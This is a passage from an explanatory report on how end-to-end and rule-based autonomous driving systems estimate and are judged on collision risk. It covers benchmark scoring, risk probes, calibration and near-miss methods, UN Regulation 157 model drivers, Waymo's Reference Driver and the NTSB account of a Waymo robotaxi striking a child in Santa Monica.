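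Networks also learn shortcuts. Over a few seconds, most cars continue what they are already doing, so a network can predict the path fairly well without using any information about the road. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists three shortcuts that researchers have documented: copying the driver's previous action, relying on the car's own speed and motion, and relying on the navigation system's target point. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) reports that models with no view of the surroundings have appeared competitive on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, when researchers graded only the predicted path.

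Dangerous moments are rare in the recordings because human drivers mostly avoid them. In the invented example from section 1, a child runs out once in 1,000 hours of driving. If the event lasts five seconds, it makes up one part in 720,000 of the data. A model that ignored the child might have an average squared error of 100 in those five seconds and 0.25 the rest of the time. Its overall error would rise by less than 0.06%, so training would barely correct the mistake.

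Developers can deliberately collect rare events. Waymo's published dataset of them, WOD-E2E, has 4,021 clips totaling about 12 hours. Developers can also simulate dangerous scenes, but a model trained on simulated images may do worse on real ones.

### Penalties and rewards

Many end-to-end models add a collision penalty during training. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a penalty on planned paths that come too close to other road users. The paper's version adds up the overlap between the car's outline and other outlines and ignores speed, so touching a parked car at 5 km/h can receive the same penalty as hitting it at 50 km/h. The penalty applies only during training, and most finished models output a path without estimating its risk.

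Fan, Li and Wang tried to teach a network the margins that human drivers keep. They calculated the time to collision between pairs of road users at several future moments in recorded traffic, and trained the network to predict it. They also penalised the network when its planned path implied a different time to collision from the one it had predicted, so that it would learn the consequences of its own plan. The network did better than earlier learned planners on nuPlan, a benchmark built from real recordings. But time to collision leaves out severity and hidden road users (see section 2), so learning to predict it teaches the network nothing about either.

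Reinforcement learning can go beyond imitating human drivers because the model can learn from crashes that never occurred in the recordings. It drives in a simulator, gaining points for progress and losing them for collisions, and training favours whatever raises its average total. This is closer to risk as section 1 defined it, because maximising the average total requires weighting each outcome's penalty by its probability. But if every collision carries the same penalty, training doesn't favour mild collisions over severe ones.

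Researchers often write the rewards as rules. For example, *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) describes Plan-R1, which first learns to predict movements much as a language model predicts words, and then trains further on rule-based rewards. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a complement to imitation, and says that planners trained purely by imitation often follow safety constraints poorly in simulation. Waymo also uses rewards in simulation (see section 3).

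### Time to collision as a grade

Researchers compare driving models on public benchmarks, and several popular ones use time to collision to grade risk. NAVSIM takes a model's planned path and simulates the car following it for four seconds through a recorded scene. In the first version, the other road users move exactly as they did in the recording. *FPD-Drive* (2026) gives the formula for the score:

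score = no at-fault collision × staying on the drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12

Each term lies between 0 and 1. According to *MomADv2* (2026), the time-to-collision term starts at 1 and drops to 0 if the car breaks a fixed safety threshold at any point in the four seconds. A plan that falls just short of the threshold therefore loses as much as one that nearly ends in a crash, and leaving more room than the threshold requires gains nothing.

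The weights imply a trade-off that a careful driver would reject. A path with 90% progress, full comfort and no violations scores 0.958. A 1% chance of an at-fault collision, which would set the score to zero, would lower the path's average score by about 0.01. An extra 2.3 percentage points of progress would offset that, so a planner that maximised its average score would accept the 1% chance of crashing in exchange for any larger gain in progress over four seconds.

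Two other benchmarks use similar formulas, which *Latent-WAM* (2026) reproduces. The HUGSIM simulator rebuilds real streets as realistic 3D scenes and lets the car drive through them.

| Benchmark | Violations that can set the score to zero | Weight of time to collision in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM-v1 | Collision, leaving the drivable area | 5/12 (42%) |
| NAVSIM-v2 | The same, plus driving the wrong way or ignoring traffic lights | 5/16 (31%) |
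| HUGSIM | Collision, leaving the drivable area | 5/7 (71%) |

None of the formulas has a term for collision severity. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) explains that HUGSIM averages the scores from every step, so a crash sets only that step's score to zero.

NAVSIM's score comes from PDM, a rule-based planner that used it to choose among candidate paths. Some learned models now train on this score too. *Driving on Registers* (2026) presents DrivoR, a model that proposes many paths and learns to score them using the benchmark's weights. It reaches 93.1 out of 100 on NAVSIM-v1, against 94.8 for human drivers. DrivoR has therefore learned to predict a hand-written risk score from camera images, which is useful, but its risk assessment has the same omissions as that score.

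A high benchmark score may not show how well a system handles rare situations. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) argues that scores in simulation quickly approach or pass the human level while dangerous failures remain undetected. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* uses a "blind" test planner to show that NAVSIM's scoring can hide whether a planner responds to other road users. *Driving on Memory* (2026) finds that NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, which runs 220 routes in the driving simulator CARLA, require very different amounts of interaction with traffic.

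### Reading risk from a planner's outputs

If a network assesses risk, its internal representations should differ between safe and dangerous plans. Xiong, Liu and colleagues tested this with RiskMonitor, a small network that monitors a trained driving model without changing it. The stronger of its two versions takes as input the model's internal representations of its own plan and of each road user, along with the predicted distances between them. It learns to predict whether the collision penalty for the plan would be above zero.

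The first test of RiskMonitor used recorded drives from nuScenes and four driving models. A plan counted as a "collision" if it came within 1 metre of a recorded road user, as 7% to 8% of plans did. When RiskMonitor's threshold was low enough to catch half of these collisions, 47% to 63% of its alarms were correct. A simple rule checked whether the plan overlapped the driving model's own predictions for other road users. It was precise when it found an overlap, but it gave no signal for 39% to 55% of the collisions.

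The researchers then let RiskMonitor brake the car in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that generates dangerous encounters from real scenes. UniAD, an end-to-end model from 2023, drove the car.

| Where the other road user was | UniAD alone | With the overlap rule | With RiskMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary ahead | 36.6% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Coming from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 14.8% |
| Coming head-on | 85.2% | 81.6% | 55.6% |
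| Average collision rate | 63.9% | 33.3% | 23.7% |

The overlap rule almost halved the collisions using only UniAD's own predictions and plan. So UniAD had often predicted that another road user would be in its path and kept to that path anyway, much like the robotaxis in section 5 that detected a hazard and drove on. RiskMonitor's advantage over the rule comes almost entirely from head-on encounters.

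This test can't show how much the extra braking would disrupt normal traffic, because every scene was dangerous and the car stayed stopped once it had braked. The false alarms on the recorded drives give some idea. RiskMonitor caught 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes at one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% at one every 30 seconds. Between 11% and 21% of the collisions involved something the driving model hadn't detected. RiskMonitor still ranked most of these as riskier than normal driving, but on UniAD it caught few of them when the researchers limited false positives to 10%.

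### Warning signs in a frozen model

In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) looked for warnings of a wider range of failures, including collisions, ignored red lights and ignored stop signs. Their probe takes internal codes from a frozen model (one whose training has finished). The codes fall into three groups, which represent other road users, the car's own motion and plan, and the map. The probe multiplies each code by learned weights to get a score, then combines the scores so that a few strong warnings stand out. Because the probe is simple, it can find only information that the model already represents fairly directly.

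The main result is a ROC-AUC of 0.833 for a probe on the DriveTransformer model, tested on Bench2Drive. This means that, given one moment from the two seconds before a failure and one ordinary moment, the probe scores the first higher 83.3% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the best baseline, which detects sudden changes in the car's plans and controls, achieved 71.5%.

The probe's better ranking did not help it catch more failures. With the threshold set so that at most 5% of ordinary moments triggered an alarm, the probe missed about half of the failures, warning of 49.7% against 50.5% for the baseline. Its warnings came slightly earlier, about 1.4 seconds ahead instead of 1.25. A 5% false alarm rate is also high, because a car that failed once in 100 hours would spend about five of those hours in false alarms.

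The probe did better on two other models, catching 72.5% of failures for UniAD and 71.3% for VAD. It also worked on new routes, with a ROC-AUC of 0.807 to 0.923, and added less than 3% to the computing time.

Most of the probe's useful information came from the codes for the car's own motion and plan. The probe caught 49.5% of DriveTransformer's failures with only these codes, almost as many as with all three groups, and 31.0% without them. One explanation is that the model's plans look different when it is about to fail, whether or not it has recognised a particular hazard. But DriveTransformer's codes exchange information throughout the network, so the code for the plan may already include information about a nearby pedestrian. Liang and colleagues say that establishing causes would require interventions, such as changing one code and checking whether the plan changes.

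Both studies found usable information about risk in models that mainly learned to imitate drivers. Neither study shows that the models use this information when they choose a path, and UniAD's crashes suggest that UniAD often fails to use it.

### Teaching risk directly

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a model to map the risk around a car. Nobody can measure the true risk at a point on the road, so the model learned from comparisons to put points in order of risk. For each frame, they picked 300 points and labelled pairs of them by which point was riskier. They ranked points where the car and another road user would be at the same time above points where their paths crossed at different times, and ranked those above points that only another road user would occupy.

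On Bench2Drive, the version that processed four frames at a time had collisions on 35 of the 220 routes, compared with 50 for the model it was based on. But the version that processed a single frame had collisions on 56 routes, compared with 45 for its baseline. So the benefit depended on the setup, and a difference of 15 routes could partly be luck. The evidence for training on comparisons is stronger. The same network completed 75.9% of routes successfully when trained on comparisons, and 70.5% when trained on hand-made risk numbers.

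The comparisons still come from hand-written rules that cover only three kinds of conflict. The risk map doesn't constrain the planner directly and influences it only through internal features they share. Tian and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and say its labels aren't comprehensive enough for real roads.

*RiSE-Drive* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) changes how a model chooses between paths. It starts with DrivoR and its 64 candidate paths. Its network predicts four ways the scene might develop, estimates how each path would turn out in each, and summarises each path's results as ten values from worst to best. It then lowers a path's score if its worst fifth, measured by the conditional value at risk from section 6, is much below its average.

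In an invented example, path A scores 80 in every case, and path B scores 95 in eight cases out of ten and 30 in the other two. B has the higher average, 82. But its worst fifth averages 30, which is 52 below that average, and RiSE-Drive subtracts half of the gap. B's score falls to 56, so the car takes A. (The real formula also subtracts a little for variation between the imagined futures.)

| Benchmark | DrivoR | RiSE-Drive |
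|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM-v1 | 93.1 | 94.2 |
| NAVSIM-v2, hard scenes | 48.3 | 51.3 |
| HUGSIM | 35.7 | 39.5 |

The gains are consistent and reduce progress only slightly. On the hard scenes in NAVSIM-v2, the model's progress fell from 70.0 to 68.7 in the second stage of the test, while its time-to-collision score rose from 88.0 to 91.3. However, all three benchmarks include time to collision in their scores, so part of the improvement comes from the model meeting that measure more often. On HUGSIM, the car still completed only about half of its route on average.

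The four futures that the network generates will include a rare disaster only if it has learned to generate one. Zhao and colleagues don't explain where the training targets for these futures come from.

*HERMES* uses language to describe rare hazards. A large vision-language model uses the camera images to generate a description of the hazards, a risk level and advice on how to drive. A smaller network turns this text, the images and the car's recent motion into a path. On Waymo's WOD-E2E test set, *HERMES* scored 7.39 on a measure based on human raters' preferences, against 7.17 for the best of the four models the researchers chose for comparison. It came first in ten of the eleven scene categories, but scored lower than that model around cyclists.

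In a separate test on Waymo's validation clips, removing the hazard descriptions lowered the score from 6.81 to 6.21. Removing the car's recent motion lowered it to 5.51, so the model relied more on what the car was already doing than on the descriptions. People had checked the descriptions for these clips, which would not be possible in a moving car. The researchers also prepared all the text in advance, so the scores don't show whether a large model could write it in time. *HERMES* still trains its model only to match the human driver's path. The text can help the model predict when a driver would be careful, but no part of the training penalises a collision.

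### Rules against networks in rare situations

Work zones are a good test because they change the usual layout of the road, and Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into closed ones (see section 5). *Dash2Sim* (2026) turned dashcam videos of work zones into simulations and used them to compare a version of PDM, a rule-based planner, with several planners that had learned from normal driving. PDM scored 20 to 35 points higher than every purely learned planner. Pluto, a hybrid in which a network proposes paths and a rule-based safety mechanism checks them, scored highest.

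This is fairly strong evidence that networks trained on ordinary traffic perform badly on unusual roads. But the test favours rule-based planners, because it gave every planner accurate information about the scene, which the software lacked in many of the failures in section 4. The rule-based planner also has a weakness in work zones, because it tends to follow the centre of the lane.

Other results are mixed. *RAD-LAD* agrees that many learned planners struggle to match PDM's reliability, but warns that benchmarks of rare situations partly reflect PDM's own limitations. A learned planner might therefore beat PDM on them without being good at rare situations in general. *RAD-LAD* improves on PDM with better rules, which can plan a new route around a problem. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, from November 2026, replaces the learned path planner in end-to-end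 systems with complete textbook planners, which do better in some cases but not in others.

Simple rules can also be hard to beat at spotting hazards. *RiskBench* (Kung, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested how well ten algorithms picked out the road users or obstacles that posed a risk in simulated scenes. The overall score combined the share of flagged objects that were real risks with the share of real risks that the algorithm flagged. A rule that flagged everything within 10 metres got the best score, 53.6, while the best learned method scored 48.6. In harmless scenes, though, the rule had a false alarm rate of 15.2%, three times that of the best learned method. These results are three years old, and newer networks may do better.

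*Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds road users with unusual roles, such as traffic police, to recorded scenes, and reports a gap between planners' scores on standard tests and their behaviour in these scenes. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) tries to combine the strengths of learned and rule-based planning. It trains a model using three rule-based planners as teachers, choosing whichever drove best in each scene. The model can then learn decisions that no human driver in the recordings had to make, but it also depends on rules that people wrote.

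### Do vision-language models perceive hazards?

A vision-language model might recognise hazards that are rare in driving data, because it is trained on a vast range of pictures and text. It may associate balls with children, for example, even if its training data never showed the two together on a road. The small models that Al Maruf and colleagues tested on photographs of roads in Bangladesh showed little sign of this ability (see section 1).

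A model can also improve driving without perceiving the hazard. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026) examines CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption. Researchers can create a safety signal by using CLIP to compare camera images with captions of safe or dangerous scenes, and use it to train a driving policy. In the study's simple simulated control tasks, the signal before a collision was stronger when hazards were far away. It didn't appear with captions that named a collision, and 73% of it remained when the researchers kept only what all the captions had in common. The signal therefore seems to have responded to the general look of the scene.

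The study covers a few configurations and no road footage, so it doesn't show that all such signals are uninformative. But it suggests a useful check for systems like *HERMES*, which is to give the network hazard text from a different scene. The developers of *HERMES* instead removed the text together with the parts of the network that process it. Worse driving with the swapped text would be better evidence that the description of the hazard matters.

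### From simulators to roads

None of these studies tested its model by having it drive on a public road. Bench2Drive, NeuroNCAP and HUGSIM are simulators. The nuScenes and WOD-E2E recordings come from real streets, but the models only proposed paths, so their mistakes never changed what happened next.

The research models are also trained on far less data than commercial ones. UniAD trained on 700 nuScenes clips of 20 seconds each, about four hours of driving. A robotaxi company records far more than that every day, including many rare situations, so its models may have learned much more about hazards. Outsiders can't check whether they have, because a probe like RiskMonitor needs access to a model's internal codes.

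The closest thing to road evidence is the accident record of Li Auto's emergency braking network, which did better than the company's rules alone (see section 3). But its developers trained it on danger directly instead of relying on it to learn the risks from ordinary driving.

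## How can a car's risk estimates be checked?

A car's risk estimates must be compared with what happens on the road, whether they come from a formula or a neural network. Weather forecasters face the same task. Their forecasts are well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which they gave a 30% chance of rain.

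Engineers can check a driving system's everyday predictions by comparing them with what happened. Suppose the software has estimated 10,000 times that a car in the next lane has a 10% chance of cutting in. If about 1,000 of those cars cut in, the predictions are calibrated. If 2,000 do, the true probability is about 20%, twice what the planner has been using.

An estimate can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose a child runs out from behind one parked car in 100,000. Software that gave every parked car a 1 in 100,000 chance of hiding such a child would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't slow down when a ball rolled out from behind one. Errors can also cancel out in the average if the software overestimates danger in sunshine and underestimates it in fog. Engineers therefore have to check each kind of situation separately, which leaves fewer events for each check.

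### Why crashes give so little feedback

The calibration of collision estimates is much harder to check. Suppose the software puts the chance of hitting a pedestrian at one in a million each time the car passes one, and the true chance is ten times higher. The car would still have a 37% chance of passing 100,000 pedestrians without hitting any. Ruling out the higher figure with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 passes without a collision.

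Braking also makes risk estimates hard to check, because nobody sees what would have happened without it. If the software estimates a 5% chance of a collision unless the car slows, and the car slows and hits nobody, the true chance could have been 5%, 50% or zero. Crash records mostly reveal underestimates, because collisions tend to happen where the software rated the danger too low to brake. Overestimates are harder to spot, because needless braking looks much like necessary braking that worked.

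Developers therefore need evidence about collisions that could have happened but didn't, which they get from near misses, simulation, and comparisons with a model of a human driver.

### How well near misses predict crashes

Crashes are too rare to provide much data, so researchers count events such as near-crashes, which are called surrogate safety measures. In *Fractional Collisions*, Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues (2025) searched nearly 8 million miles of recordings from SHRP2, a US project that fitted volunteers' cars with instruments. They found 33 crashes and 497 near-crashes, or about 15 near-crashes per crash, among conflicts between two road users on ordinary streets, excluding some types of conflict.

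To turn a count of near misses into a crash rate, researchers need to know how many near misses occur per crash, and they can only learn that from crashes. With only 33 crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 11 to 22 near misses per crash due to chance alone. The ratio may also be different for robotaxis, because one that reacts faster than people could have as many near misses as they do but fewer crashes.

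Near misses are least useful when the software doesn't detect the hazard. SHRP2's analysts identified near-crashes by the volunteer driver's evasive manoeuvre, but a robotaxi that hasn't detected a chain across a driveway won't brake or swerve to avoid it. It will either hit the chain or miss it by luck, and nobody records such a miss.

Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos, of the Dutch research institute TNO, argue in *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment* that no statistical analysis of surrogate measures, such as near misses, can quantify the risk that remains when a system is released. Their claim seems slightly too strong, since a stable ratio of near misses to crashes would make it possible to estimate crash risk from near misses, but new software can change that ratio. Roy-Singh and colleagues at the self-driving company Nuro say only that surrogate measures are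 inadequate on their own for establishing absolute risk. Near misses are still useful for finding faults.

### Fractional collisions

Nuro instead estimates how often a conflict would have ended in a crash. Analysts and software first identify who started the conflict, who had to respond, and the earliest moment the responder could have noticed it. A program then replays the conflict, varying how soon the responder reacts and how hard they brake. The range of reactions comes from published studies of human drivers and from Nuro's own recordings.

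Each replay ends in a miss or a collision, and the program assigns each collision a severity class based on speed. For crashes between vehicles, the class depends on the sudden change in a vehicle's speed. A change below about 6 mph counts as property damage, and a larger change counts as an injury crash, with a separate class above 20 mph. For crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, the boundaries are impact speeds of 5 and 15 mph.

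In one example, a cyclist rides out in front of a car. When the replays are weighted by how likely each reaction is, 20% end in an injury crash, 30% in a minor crash and 50% in no crash. The conflict therefore counts as 0.2 injury crashes and 0.3 minor ones. Adding up these fractions over many conflicts gives an expected number of crashes. Researchers can test the calibration of the whole method by comparing this number with the real one.

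Roy-Singh and colleagues ran the test on scenes from SHRP2 and on dashcam videos from the company Nexar.

| Scenes | Actual crashes | Predicted crashes | Crashes if nobody reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 from SHRP2 | 17 | 17.15 | 34 |
| 168 from Nexar | 131 | 78.7 | 141 |

The SHRP2 prediction is within 1% of the real total, but this is much weaker evidence than it looks because the predicted total depends on the mix of scenes. A scene that ended in a crash counts as less than one crash, because some drivers would have avoided it, while a near-crash counts as more than zero. The 17 crashes added up to 12.6 and the 65 near-crashes to 4.6. The researchers had chosen about four near-crashes for every crash, but the database contained 15 for every crash. If the other scenes in the database resembled the chosen ones, the method would predict about 59 crashes instead of the actual 33.

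The Nexar scenes, by contrast, were mostly crashes, and the method predicted 40% too few crashes. Roy-Singh and colleagues attribute part of this error to the mix of scenes and say that an accurate total requires a representative share of near-crashes. The method's predictions of severity were also less accurate. For the SHRP2 scenes, it predicted two crashes in the most severe class, where there were none, and three in the mildest, where there were seven.

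Fractional collisions are more convincing as a way to compare drivers in the same scenes. When Nuro's software took the responder's place in 205 reconstructed scenes, it crashed 26 times, compared with 103 for the real drivers. The 68 crashes that the method predicted for people in general are a fairer comparison, because many of the scenes were collected only because someone had crashed.

The method can also reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt. Nuro re-simulated 250,000 miles of recorded driving with a new version of its software and found six conflicts that the software had started and that could have led to a crash. Their combined estimated risk was 0.4 injury crashes and 1.7 property-damage crashes. But the simulated responders mostly brake and don't swerve, which seems to have exaggerated the danger in some conflicts with cyclists.

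### Scenario databases and the data they lack

TNO's researchers record many hours of driving in ordinary traffic, sort events into categories such as "another car cuts in", and describe each event with a few numbers, such as the gap and the two speeds. They estimate how common each combination of numbers is, then simulate how the automated system would handle thousands of combinations, including many that never appeared in the recordings. They then multiply how often each category of event occurs by the probability that such an event ends in a crash, much as in BMW's framework (see section 1).

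In *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) worked out how uncertain the result is when the recordings are incomplete. They used recordings of 63 hours of driving by 20 people on a fixed route and tested a simple adaptive cruise control with no driver to intervene.

| Event | Times per hour | Chance of a crash | Crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
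| Car ahead brakes | 20.6 | 0.73% | 0.151 ± 0.033 |
| Another car cuts in | 4.7 | 0.19% | 0.009 ± 0.007 |
| Slower car ahead | 4.6 | 0.92% | 0.043 ± 0.024 |

The crash rates are high because the controller was deliberately basic. The uncertainties are more informative. For cut-ins, one standard deviation is 75% of the estimate. To measure the effect of limited data, de Gelder and Op den Camp drew new sets of events at random from the recorded ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the crash probability 1,000 times. If a few unusual events largely determine the result, it varies a lot between sets.

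Running more simulations would hardly have reduced the uncertainty in the crash probabilities, because limited recordings contributed 11 to 38 times as much of it as the limited number of simulation runs did. To make the simulations efficient, the researchers started with 10,000 random runs, picked the 200 with the shortest time to collision, ran 10,000 more that resembled those, and weighted the results to correct for the selection.

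Since uncertainty usually shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, reducing it from 75% to 10% would take about 3,500 hours of recordings. A good automated system would need far more because it crashes only in very unusual events. Even in this small study, one unusual event visibly raised the estimated risk when, after about 37 hours, the recorded car came up at 100 km/h behind a vehicle doing 41 km/h.

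De Gelder and Op den Camp give the example of a developer who wants to claim, with 95% certainty, less than one death per 10 million hours. Road tests alone would take far too long to prove this (see section 2). Simulation can reduce the driving needed, but only if the simulated cars, sensors and people behave like real ones. The study's simulations did not include sensor errors, and such errors caused several of the failures in section 4.

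The calculation also leaves out kinds of event that nobody has recorded. De Gelder and Op den Camp compare estimating what is missing to estimating how many species live in a forest from those a biologist has already seen. Suppose 10,000 recorded events include 20 kinds that each occurred only once. A standard method, the Good–Turing estimate, puts the chance that the next event will be of a new kind at 20 in 10,000. A car that meets 30 events an hour would then meet a new kind of event about every 17 hours. The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous that event will be.

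A situation that is routine for one driving system can become critical for another. Op den Camp and colleagues therefore call it a misconception that testers can save effort by testing only situations that are already dangerous. The school buses in section 5 are an example, since waiting behind one is easy for most drivers.

Simulation can also show what might have happened if the car had not braked. Engineers can recreate a moment when a car estimated a 5% chance of a collision, make the simulated car hold its speed, and run the scene 1,000 times, varying how the other road users behave. If the estimate was accurate, about 50 runs should end in a collision. But if the simulator learned how people behave from the same recordings as the car's prediction software, both may make the same mistakes.

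### The model drivers in UN Regulation 157

Many developers and regulators compare the car with a human driver instead of estimating its absolute risk. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver watching the road. Such a system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Under the regulation's guidance, a collision counts as preventable if a competent and careful human driver, described by formulas, could have avoided it.

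In the simpler of its two models, the driver notices a car cutting in once it has drifted 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, which then builds up over 0.6 seconds to about 7.6 m/s². If the driver is travelling at 30 m/s and the other car at 22 m/s, the driver needs a gap of about 16 metres at the moment of noticing to avoid a crash. With a gap of 20 metres, the crash is preventable and the automated system has to avoid it, whereas with a gap of 12 metres the model driver would crash too.

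The other model uses fuzzy logic, which can treat a situation as partly safe and partly unsafe. The driver in this model starts to brake gently before an emergency develops, and so avoids some crashes that are unpreventable under the simpler model. The choice of model therefore changes what the law requires of the car. Both models describe motorway traffic and don't cover how fast to drive past a school.

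### Waymo's Reference Driver

For several years, Waymo has compared its cars with a model it calls NIEON (a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict). *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using reconstructions of fatal crashes. In 16 conflicts, Waymo's software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and the NIEON driver removed 84%. Waymo's system left less than half as much risk, but the sample is small and the test concerned responses to dangerous behaviour by others.

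In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a more elaborate model, the Reference Driver (ReD), developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react, while ReD also predicts what the person would do. ReD is based on active inference, a neuroscience theory that people act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated driver that judges another vehicle's distance and speed from how large it looks and how quickly its apparent size grows, so it can't detect a small speed difference far away. The driver imagines many paths the vehicle might take, and favours those that obey the rules of the road until the vehicle breaks one. Surprise builds up as events depart from what the driver wants. When it reaches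 a threshold, the driver makes a new plan, weighing collisions and their severity against speed, lane position and the effort of braking or steering hard.

In one simulation, the driver follows another car at 15 m/s with a 1.5-second gap. After the car ahead brakes, the driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, 0.6 seconds to build up enough surprise, and 0.2 seconds to move a foot to the brake, for a total delay of 1.4 seconds.

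The researchers tuned the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car straying into the driver's lane. They then tested it with the same settings on a third, in which a car turns right into the driver's path. Its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator. This is good evidence that the model can generalise, at least to another conflict with a single car. None of the three situations involved a pedestrian.

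ReD also reproduces human failures. When the oncoming car strayed at a medium angle, most people in the simulator study crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. This fell to 52% when the model evaluated ten times as many plans. A faithful model of people is valuable for research, but using it as a safety benchmark needs further justification. Waymo describes ReD as a "careful and competent" driver, but the researchers fitted it to the behavior of ordinary study participants. If most attentive people crash in some situation, a system could match the benchmark and still crash there.

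Waymo says that ReD can model how a driver anticipates danger and avoids getting into a conflict. But in the tests with a braking car ahead, the driver's preferred speed was just the speed at which the simulation started. To use the model near a school, someone would have to decide what speed a careful driver prefers there, or show that the model produces a sensible speed without being given one. The model assigns higher value to actions that reveal more about an uncertain scene, which could help. Schumann and colleagues report that this affects its driving when visibility is limited.

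### The child in Santa Monica

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how the Waymo robotaxi mentioned in Section 1 struck a child near a primary school on 23 January 2026. At about 8:30 am, the empty car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned left into 24th Street. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The robotaxi, travelling at 17 mph, braked and hit her near its front right headlight. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

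Waymo says its car slowed to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and says, based on its "peer-reviewed model", that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, 2026). Waymo didn't name the model, and it made the statement more than four months before it announced ReD.

The comparison is plausible. If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.2 metres and slowing to 14 mph takes 1.2 metres. At 17 mph, the car covers the 2-metre difference in about a quarter of a second, so Waymo is in effect claiming that its car started to brake that much earlier than a person would. The earlier braking matters because a child is much less likely to be seriously injured at 6 mph than at 14.

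But Waymo's comparison puts the human driver in the "same situation", presumably with the same starting speed. If the human takes one second to react and the child's path doesn't change, the same assumptions show how much that speed matters.

| Speed before braking | Robotaxi's impact speed | Human driver's impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 8 mph |
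| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

A human driver going 13 mph would have done better than the robotaxi did at 17 mph. The real difference could be larger, because the child came from the car's left and had almost crossed in front of it, and a slower car would have given her time to get clear. These figures are rough because Waymo hasn't published the reaction times or the braking force.

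The car hit her in a 25 mph zone, only about 40 feet after a 15 mph zone had ended. That distance takes 1.6 seconds at 17 mph, so the car's 17 mph seems less cautious than the 25 mph limit alone would suggest. The car had also just turned at a junction with a stop sign, so it may still have been speeding up as it passed the queue.

There is a good case that a careful driver would have been slower, because the school, the time of day and the waiting cars all suggested that a child might get out and cross. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes a statement from Waymo that its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge. Detecting her quickly doesn't show that the car had allowed for a child it couldn't yet see. According to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, Koopman argues that the right comparison is a careful and competent driver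 who adjusts to the context.

In the car's defense, Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco told KQED that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit, unlike many drivers in school zones, and that a faster car would have caused a much worse collision. He is probably right about typical drivers, so the robotaxi may have done better than most drivers would have, but worse than a careful one.

One collision also doesn't prove that the car's risk estimate was wrong. If the software correctly estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a child running out, a fleet that passed 10,000 such queues would still meet one such child on average. Investigators would need to know what the software estimated and why it treated 17 mph as acceptable.

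NHTSA (2026) is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" and has asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones and groups of children. It also requested video of the car's planned path and the paths it predicted for other road users, which could show whether the car predicted that anyone would step out. The public copy of Waymo's reply omits the answers.

The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its account in March. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* reported that the agency had concluded the car did not behave recklessly, but the NTSB's account contains no such conclusion. Reuters mentioned NHTSA's investigation on 9 November but reported no outcome.

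### What safety cases and regulations require

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its operating conditions. Waymo's rests on twelve criteria that the company checks before it releases new software, which Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe. Several of them use the methods above:

- For each cause of a hazard, engineers estimate the probability of harm and the worst plausible severity, and compare the result with a target.
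- In simulated conflicts that other road users start, the software has to reach a minimum score against a model driver such as NIEON.
- Waymo predicts collisions per million miles at each level of severity, using real and simulated events, and compares them with human rates.

Other criteria cover traffic law, blocked roads and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. Using several methods makes sense, since each has different weaknesses. But Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how strict the tests are. They also say nobody can yet combine all the sources of risk into one number. Comparing the software with a model driver only in conflicts that others start could fail to test how fast the car should have been going before the conflict began, which is the question in the Santa Monica case. Waymo's predicted collision rates should capture some of that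 risk if its simulations include enough children behind parked cars.

Regulation 157 requires a system to be free of "unreasonable risks", which leaves room for argument about what is reasonable. Op den Camp and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the UN's guidance on testing described a process for assessing safety but not a way to quantify the results. They proposed estimating deaths or serious injuries per hour, along with the uncertainty from incomplete data.

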